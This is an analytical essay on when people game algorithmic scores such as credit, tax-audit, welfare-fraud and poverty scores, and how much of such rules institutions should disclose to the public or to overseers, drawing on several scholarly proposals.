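People can rarely be sure how much their efforts will raise a score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can improve, game the score or do nothing. In the model, improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score more.

In these simulations, the people closest to the cut-off are the most likely to game. Scores run from 0 to 1. Gaming costs 0.2 of the value of being accepted and raises a score by 0.07 to 0.45. Improvement costs 0.3 and raises an unqualified person's score by 0.45 to 0.85. Someone who is 0.05 below the cut-off will get in either way, so she games because it costs less. Someone who is 0.4 below will certainly get in if she improves but has only about a one in nine chance if she games, so she improves.

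A firm that expects these responses usually sets a higher cut-off. This puts unqualified people further from it, so fewer can get in by gaming. If improvement is feasible, more of them improve. But some qualified people who would have passed the lower cut-off now have to game or improve to get in, like the qualified applicants in Braverman and Garg's example who had to pay to keep their places.

Fairness rules can discourage real improvement. To accept equal shares of two groups, a firm generally lowers the cut-off for the group with lower scores. More of that group's members are then accepted without changing anything or by gaming the score, so fewer improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh simulated this using FICO score data in which 34% of Black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers counted as qualified. When the firm ignored how people would respond, a smaller share of the Black group ended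 up qualified than without the fairness rule. A firm that anticipated the responses needed to lower the cut-off only slightly and preserved much more of the improvement.

These results are a warning about incentives, but they don't show how real borrowers would respond, because Alhanouti and Naghizadeh used real people's score data but simulated their responses. Their assumed gains also look too large. They cite improvements of roughly 45 to 85 points, which they converted to 0.45 to 0.85 of the whole scale. On FICO's usual scale, 85 points is only about 0.15 of the range. With smaller gains, many people far below the cut-off would have no realistic way to reach it, and a higher cut-off might discourage them altogether.

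### Why fraud scores fit the idea badly

A fraud investigator wants to catch people who have broken the rules, whereas a teacher wants to help students learn. Most honest taxpayers and benefit claimants have nothing to improve. For example, a mother in France whose benefits raise her fraud score isn't doing anything the agency wants her to stop.

The behaviour a score is meant to encourage is expensive for a dishonest person. Suppose a self-employed woman hides $20,000 of income and saves $6,000 in tax. She could lower her audit score by declaring the income, which would cost her the $6,000, or by changing a few suspicious entries on her return, which might take an hour. No choice of weights will make honesty cheaper for her unless faking all the relevant entries costs more than $6,000. This condition is hardest to meet for people committing the largest frauds, because they would lose the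 most by being honest.

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that early research treated spam detection as a zero-sum game. A spammer who gets past a filter has no more interest in sending useful messages than before. Watching how people respond doesn't help much either, since fraudsters fake their features and an agency learns the truth only about the cases it investigates.

Agencies can still encourage honesty with penalties and random audits. A few of their checks also fit the proposal. In the Dutch SyRI system, for example, a claimant could pass one check by declaring her bank account to both the tax and welfare offices.

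## What decides whether disclosure leads to gaming, and who should see the rule

An institution that can't make honesty the easiest way to a good score has to decide how much of its rule to disclose. In a 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg proposed asking how closely the proxy is tied to the quality it is meant to measure, how easily the people scored can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to wrong decisions. Disclosure does harm only if the tie is loose, the change is worth making, and the person gets a result she doesn't deserve. Unless all three conditions hold, they argued, the threat of gaming is a weak reason for secrecy.

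Even if anyone can change a feature, doing so may create problems for the people a rule is meant to catch. Cofone and Strandburg gave the example of an algorithm that looks for drug smugglers among passengers who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute. A smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but she probably pays cash to avoid leaving a data trail and books late because of how her suppliers work. Passing the check would then make her business riskier or slower.

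The table applies the three questions to the cases in the earlier sections.

| Rule | Is the proxy close? | Can people alter it? | Would that cause wrong decisions? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit score | Close for defaults, looser for the age of an address or card | The timing of applications, yes; most of the rest only slowly | Sometimes, as when a struggling borrower bunches her applications | Evidence missing: the formula has been public only since March 2026 |
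| US credit scores | Close for payment history, loose for card balances and rented histories | Yes, within weeks | Often for rented histories, less often for balances | Prediction holds: companies sold rented histories, though nobody knows how many people bought them |
| Cash reports | Loose | Yes, by splitting a deposit | Yes if the money is criminal, but most of the seized money reviewed had no known link to other crime | Prediction holds: many owners admitted staying below $10,000, but nobody knows how much crime this hid |
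| Tax audits | Loose for single entries on a return | Yes, taxpayers supply many of the entries | Yes, a cheat escapes an audit | Evidence missing: the formula is secret |
| Welfare-fraud scores (Rotterdam, France) | Loose | Seldom, since most features are hard to change or easy to check | Yes if a claimant hides income | Evidence missing: Rotterdam dropped its model before outsiders saw it, and France published its score only in January 2026 |
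| Poverty scores (Colombia, Indonesia) | Fairly loose | Families can hide a few possessions; Colombian officials could change any answer | Yes, if the family isn't poor | Prediction holds: Colombian scores bunched below the cut-off, and some Indonesians hid televisions |

In every documented case of gaming, the rule used a loose proxy that people could easily alter. This supports using the test to find weak rules, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure. Colombia is the only case where gaming grew after officials learned a formula, and people there were also learning that they needed a low score. American companies sold credit histories while the weights were secret, and the threshold for cash reports has always been public. The Kenyan experiment is better evidence of disclosure's effect because the researchers randomly chose who saw the formula. In the main comparison, publishing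 an ordinary rule made it less accurate, though the stakes were small.

Cofone and Strandburg anticipated the American result. Some features are so obviously relevant that people can guess they count, as borrowers can guess that lenders dislike heavy debts. For those features, disclosure can increase gaming only if it gives details about how much each one counts.

The Colombian case fits their argument less well. They expected false data to be a minor problem, because institutions can check what people report or get the data elsewhere, and few people can break into a database. But Colombian officials didn't need to break in, because they entered the answers themselves. An institution therefore has to consider which of the people who handle the data, including its own staff, can alter a feature.

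### What an institution can publish safely

People can game some parts of a decision system but not others. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime if released. The available records show arrests, so the designers train a model to predict whether he will be arrested again. A prisoner who knows that good behaviour counts can behave well until his hearing. But he can't change the designers' decision to predict arrests, so they can disclose it without helping him game the model. Outsiders can then object that arrests also depend on whom the police choose to stop.

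The choice of target also mattered in American tax audits, where it accounted for much of the racial gap in audit rates among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit. Here, though, disclosing the target could help people cheat. If the tax agency announced that it was looking mainly for overclaimed credits, people who hid business income would know they ran less risk and could hide more, even though they couldn't change the target. Publishing the target may still be worthwhile, because otherwise nobody outside the agency can ask whether it is looking for the right thing.

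An institution can also list its features without the weights, as FICO roughly does. Cofone and Strandburg noted that Canadian banks have had open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008. They said they saw no gaming of these criteria, since applicants can't easily fake their income, employment or liquid assets, but they gave no figures.

### Showing the rule only to overseers

De Laat concluded that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything: the data, the model and how the institution uses it. People affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it, but the public should not normally see the model. The reasons for limiting disclosure were that people could game the model, published datasets could expose private information, and companies would resist giving up their trade secrets.

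De Laat also worried about stigma. If a security agency published a profile that counted a religion or ethnic origin against travellers, it would encourage suspicion of everyone who shares that religion or origin. The three-question test doesn't detect this harm. Under that test, features that people can't change are the safest to publish, but they are also the most likely to stigmatise. Secrecy is a poor remedy because it also keeps people who fit the profile from objecting. As alternatives, De Laat mentioned removing such features or correcting the model for discrimination.

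In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Special Operations Command, also favours showing the details to overseers. Talbert distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the criteria to the people whom the system evaluates. Talbert considers the latter risky when three conditions hold together:

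- the people evaluated have strong incentives to optimise against the system;
- they have the technical capacity to infer how inputs affect decisions;
- there is a gap between what the algorithm measures and the outcome it is meant to achieve.

In such cases, Talbert would still tell people that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and would give them a way to challenge the result. Regulators, auditors and qualified researchers would see the rest under controlled access. The US Census Bureau already runs secure research centres where approved researchers work with confidential data.

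Talbert's two main examples are credit scores and search rankings, which both gave rise to an industry of advisers. But FICO's weights were secret while the credit advice industry grew, which shows that people can exploit a gap without operational transparency. The condition about technical capacity is also a problem for the argument, because secrecy least hinders the people who can infer how a rule works. A company can learn what a search engine rewards by testing thousands of web pages, while the owner of one small shop would need to be told.

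Talbert also doesn't consider whether people can change the inputs. Rotterdam's fraud score could easily have met all three conditions, since a cheat had a strong reason to avoid investigation, a skilled adviser could have experimented with a copy of the model, and the model was only slightly better than chance. Talbert's test would therefore have kept the model secret from welfare recipients, while Cofone and Strandburg's would have allowed the city to publish much of it, because people can't change their age to avoid an investigation.

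### Secrecy as a cover for poor design

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object that these proposals can trust institutions too much. A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), has different interests, and knows more about her own actions than the principal does. They treat public agencies as agents of the public, and do the same for private lenders, landlords and employers where the law gives them duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate.

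Such an agent may spend too little on accuracy, or may work hard to prevent the mistakes people would blame it for and neglect the rest. Amazon once built a model to screen job applications, and it put women at a disadvantage because the company had trained it on its own past hiring. An employer with more good applicants than jobs loses little if its software rejects many qualified women, since it can still fill the posts, but those women lose a chance at the job. The same employer decides whether outsiders can see the software. If it refuses because it fears embarrassment, it can cite gaming as a more respectable reason.

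Cofone and Strandburg therefore want outsiders to check a system's results before anyone decides whether to publish its rule. They would require institutions to report an error profile for each group, showing how often the system wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly harms them, because an overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system is wrong about 10% of people overall, but about only 3% of one group and 35% of another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of the total, so most people would have little reason to complain.

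A system that makes few mistakes about any group is usually hard to game, because people can rarely produce the right features without having the quality those features indicate. The exception is a system that relies on an accurate proxy people can abandon at will. For example, police who watch a gang's secret hideout can identify its members very reliably, but only until the gang finds out and moves.

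If a system makes many mistakes, gaming can't do much more damage, and someone who alters her result may well be correcting an error. If gaming had made Rotterdam's model no better than chance, the city would have lost about 11 findings per 100 checks and could have replaced the model with a lottery.

Real conflicts arise with systems of middling accuracy, and for these Cofone and Strandburg look at which mistakes the institution accepts. If a lender wrongly refuses many good applicants and wrongly accepts few bad ones, its fear of gaming is plausible, since gaming would add the kind of mistake it has tried to avoid. But if it already accepts many bad applicants and objects to disclosure because a few more might get in, it is probably hiding something else.

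An institution can have a good reason to make one kind of error more often than another. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family is worse than wrongly giving it to a family that could manage without it, so a welfare agency should prefer the second mistake. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore let the institution defend its error profile. If it can't explain a large imbalance between the two kinds of error, or a large difference between groups, it would have to disclose more.

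### Disclosure in stages

In this scheme, an institution would start by publishing its error profile and the share of each group that gets a good result. Cofone and Strandburg would often add the target and the sources of the training data. If these disclosures raised doubts, a regulator or court could order more, such as the features, the code with sensitive parts removed, or the complete model. Auditors, an expert agency or lawyers bound by a court order might see details withheld from the public. Approved researchers could work in what the article calls a "walled garden", where they could run only certain tests. Never having calculated an error profile would not excuse a designer from disclosing one, because policymakers could bar use of the system until the designer produced it.

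The scheme would probably have exposed the racial gap in American tax audits sooner, since its first stage includes results by group. But the IRS doesn't record race, so it would have had to estimate those results for each race, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

Amsterdam's fraud model looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants by one common measure and to Dutch applicants by another. An agency could therefore choose whichever measure makes its model look fair. A law that used error profiles as a trigger would need to name the measure in advance or require several.

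Many institutions, including lenders, also can't fully calculate their error rates. Agencies that check some cases at random, as the tax agency and Rotterdam did, can estimate them better. When the correct outcomes are unknown, Cofone and Strandburg would use the distribution of results across groups, which anyone with the records can calculate. An uneven distribution is weaker evidence of a fault than error rates are, since even a perfectly accurate version of the French score would select some groups more often than others.

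### Overseers without skill or will

Restricted access only helps if the people with access use it. Talbert considered the objection that regulators may fail to act, and that public disclosure would let individuals sue instead, but replied that this would shift enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. Talbert preferred to give auditors the power to inspect private models, require institutions to report significant differences between groups to the regulator, and give individuals a right to challenge decisions.

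This is sensible, but a regulator that ignores a model can also ignore a report. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem. An auditor paid by the company may be lenient, and an agency may protect a fellow agency. They recommend independent auditors for both the public and private sectors, provided someone monitors how the auditors are funded, and expert agencies mainly for private companies. Overseers also need to understand both statistics and the field in question, a rare combination.

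The earlier cases support these worries. In Amsterdam, the objections to the fraud model came from benefit recipients and their advocates, not from its official reviewers. In the United States, the Treasury's inspector general exposed the seizures of legally earned cash only after the government had taken the money. The researchers who measured the racial gap in audits were skilled, but their access depended on the government's goodwill.

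A published error profile offers some protection here, because the public could see that something was wrong without knowing the formula, even if the overseer said nothing.

### Adversaries who read every disclosure

The case for full publication is weakest when the people being scored are organised, patient and dishonest. An exact formula would have saved the Kenyan fraudster with the 30 SIM cards months of testing. According to research cited by Cofone and Strandburg, Uber drivers used online communities to organise against the company's system, and Uber kept changing the system to close the loopholes. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of secrecy, but they accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available because a sound rule would be too difficult or expensive to build.

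Oversight access suits this situation if the overseers have nothing to gain from the scores. In Colombia, the government explained its poverty formula to municipal administrators, not to the public, but some of them had a reason to cheat. The researchers who studied American tax audits had no comparable reason to misuse what they learned.

Secrecy can't stop a patient adversary forever either, so a lender that hides its rule still has to limit how often one person can test it, for instance by detecting when 30 phone numbers belong to the same person.

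### Winners and losers

The arguments so far treat gaming as something to prevent unless disclosure brings a larger benefit. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, use "gaming" neutrally to cover staying out of a system's reach, changing behaviour, reporting false information, and flooding the system with misleading data. Gaming can take forms that few people would call parasitic. In 2016, for example, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, because of a rumour that police were using check-ins to find protesters.

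Institutions respond to gaming by hiding the rule, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, or switching to features that people can't alter. Bambauer and Zarsky evaluate these responses by their effects on accuracy, people's control over how others judge them, fairness between groups, and wasted effort. A response can help with one of these and hurt another. For instance, SCHUFA's points for old accounts are hard to game, but they keep young people's scores down.

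Gaming takes information, time and money, so wealthier and better-educated people usually do it more successfully, although poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. People who refuse to lie are at a disadvantage against those who are willing to. Bambauer and Zarsky also expect society to condemn poor people as cheats for behaviour it would call shrewd in rich people. Nobody prosecutes students for gaining an advantage on the SAT, the American college admission test, by paying for a preparation course that others can't afford.

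According to Bambauer and Zarsky, American laws on credit, insurance and employment often make gaming easier, because they require openness or forbid institutions to use certain data. Tax and criminal law make it harder by compelling people to tell the truth and by banning some kinds of avoidance. For example, a borrower may legally pay down her credit card just before applying for a loan, but a shopkeeper commits a crime if she splits up deposits of lawfully earned cash to avoid a cash report. Lawmakers seldom explain which value they are putting first, which Bambauer and Zarsky think confuses the debates.

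Lawmakers can also remove the reason to game by telling an institution to stop sorting people. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars health insurers from considering existing illnesses when they set the terms of a plan. Applicants then gain nothing by hiding an illness, but healthy customers pay more to cover the sick. A lottery has a similar effect because applicants can't improve their odds.

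Bambauer and Zarsky set out these choices without ranking the values, so their account can't settle whether a particular rule should be public. It does help when nobody oversees the system. If nobody corrects a biased hiring system, an applicant may have no remedy except changing the name on her CV to avoid the bias, which Cofone and Strandburg counted as correcting an error. A money launderer who avoids detection corrects no such error, and her freedom to do so is hardly a reason to publish the rule.

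### Exceptions written into law

The European Union compromised in its 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business customers. Marketplaces and search engines had to publish the main parameters that determined their rankings and explain why some mattered more than others, so a hotel could learn what raised its position on a booking site. But the platforms did not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

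This wording sets a higher standard than a general fear of gaming, and it fits the three-question test fairly well because it concerns harm to consumers, not just strategic behaviour. A hotel that moves up the ranking by cleaning its rooms harms nobody. But the platform still makes the first judgement about what is too dangerous to publish, and it has the interest in secrecy that Cofone and Strandburg warn about.

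Other laws give that judgement to different bodies. The American tax agency decides for itself, while the EU court's 2025 ruling on credit assessments leaves the decision to a court or data protection authority. The EU court's approach protects a genuine secret just as well, but a company can't keep a badly designed score hidden merely by saying that people would game it.
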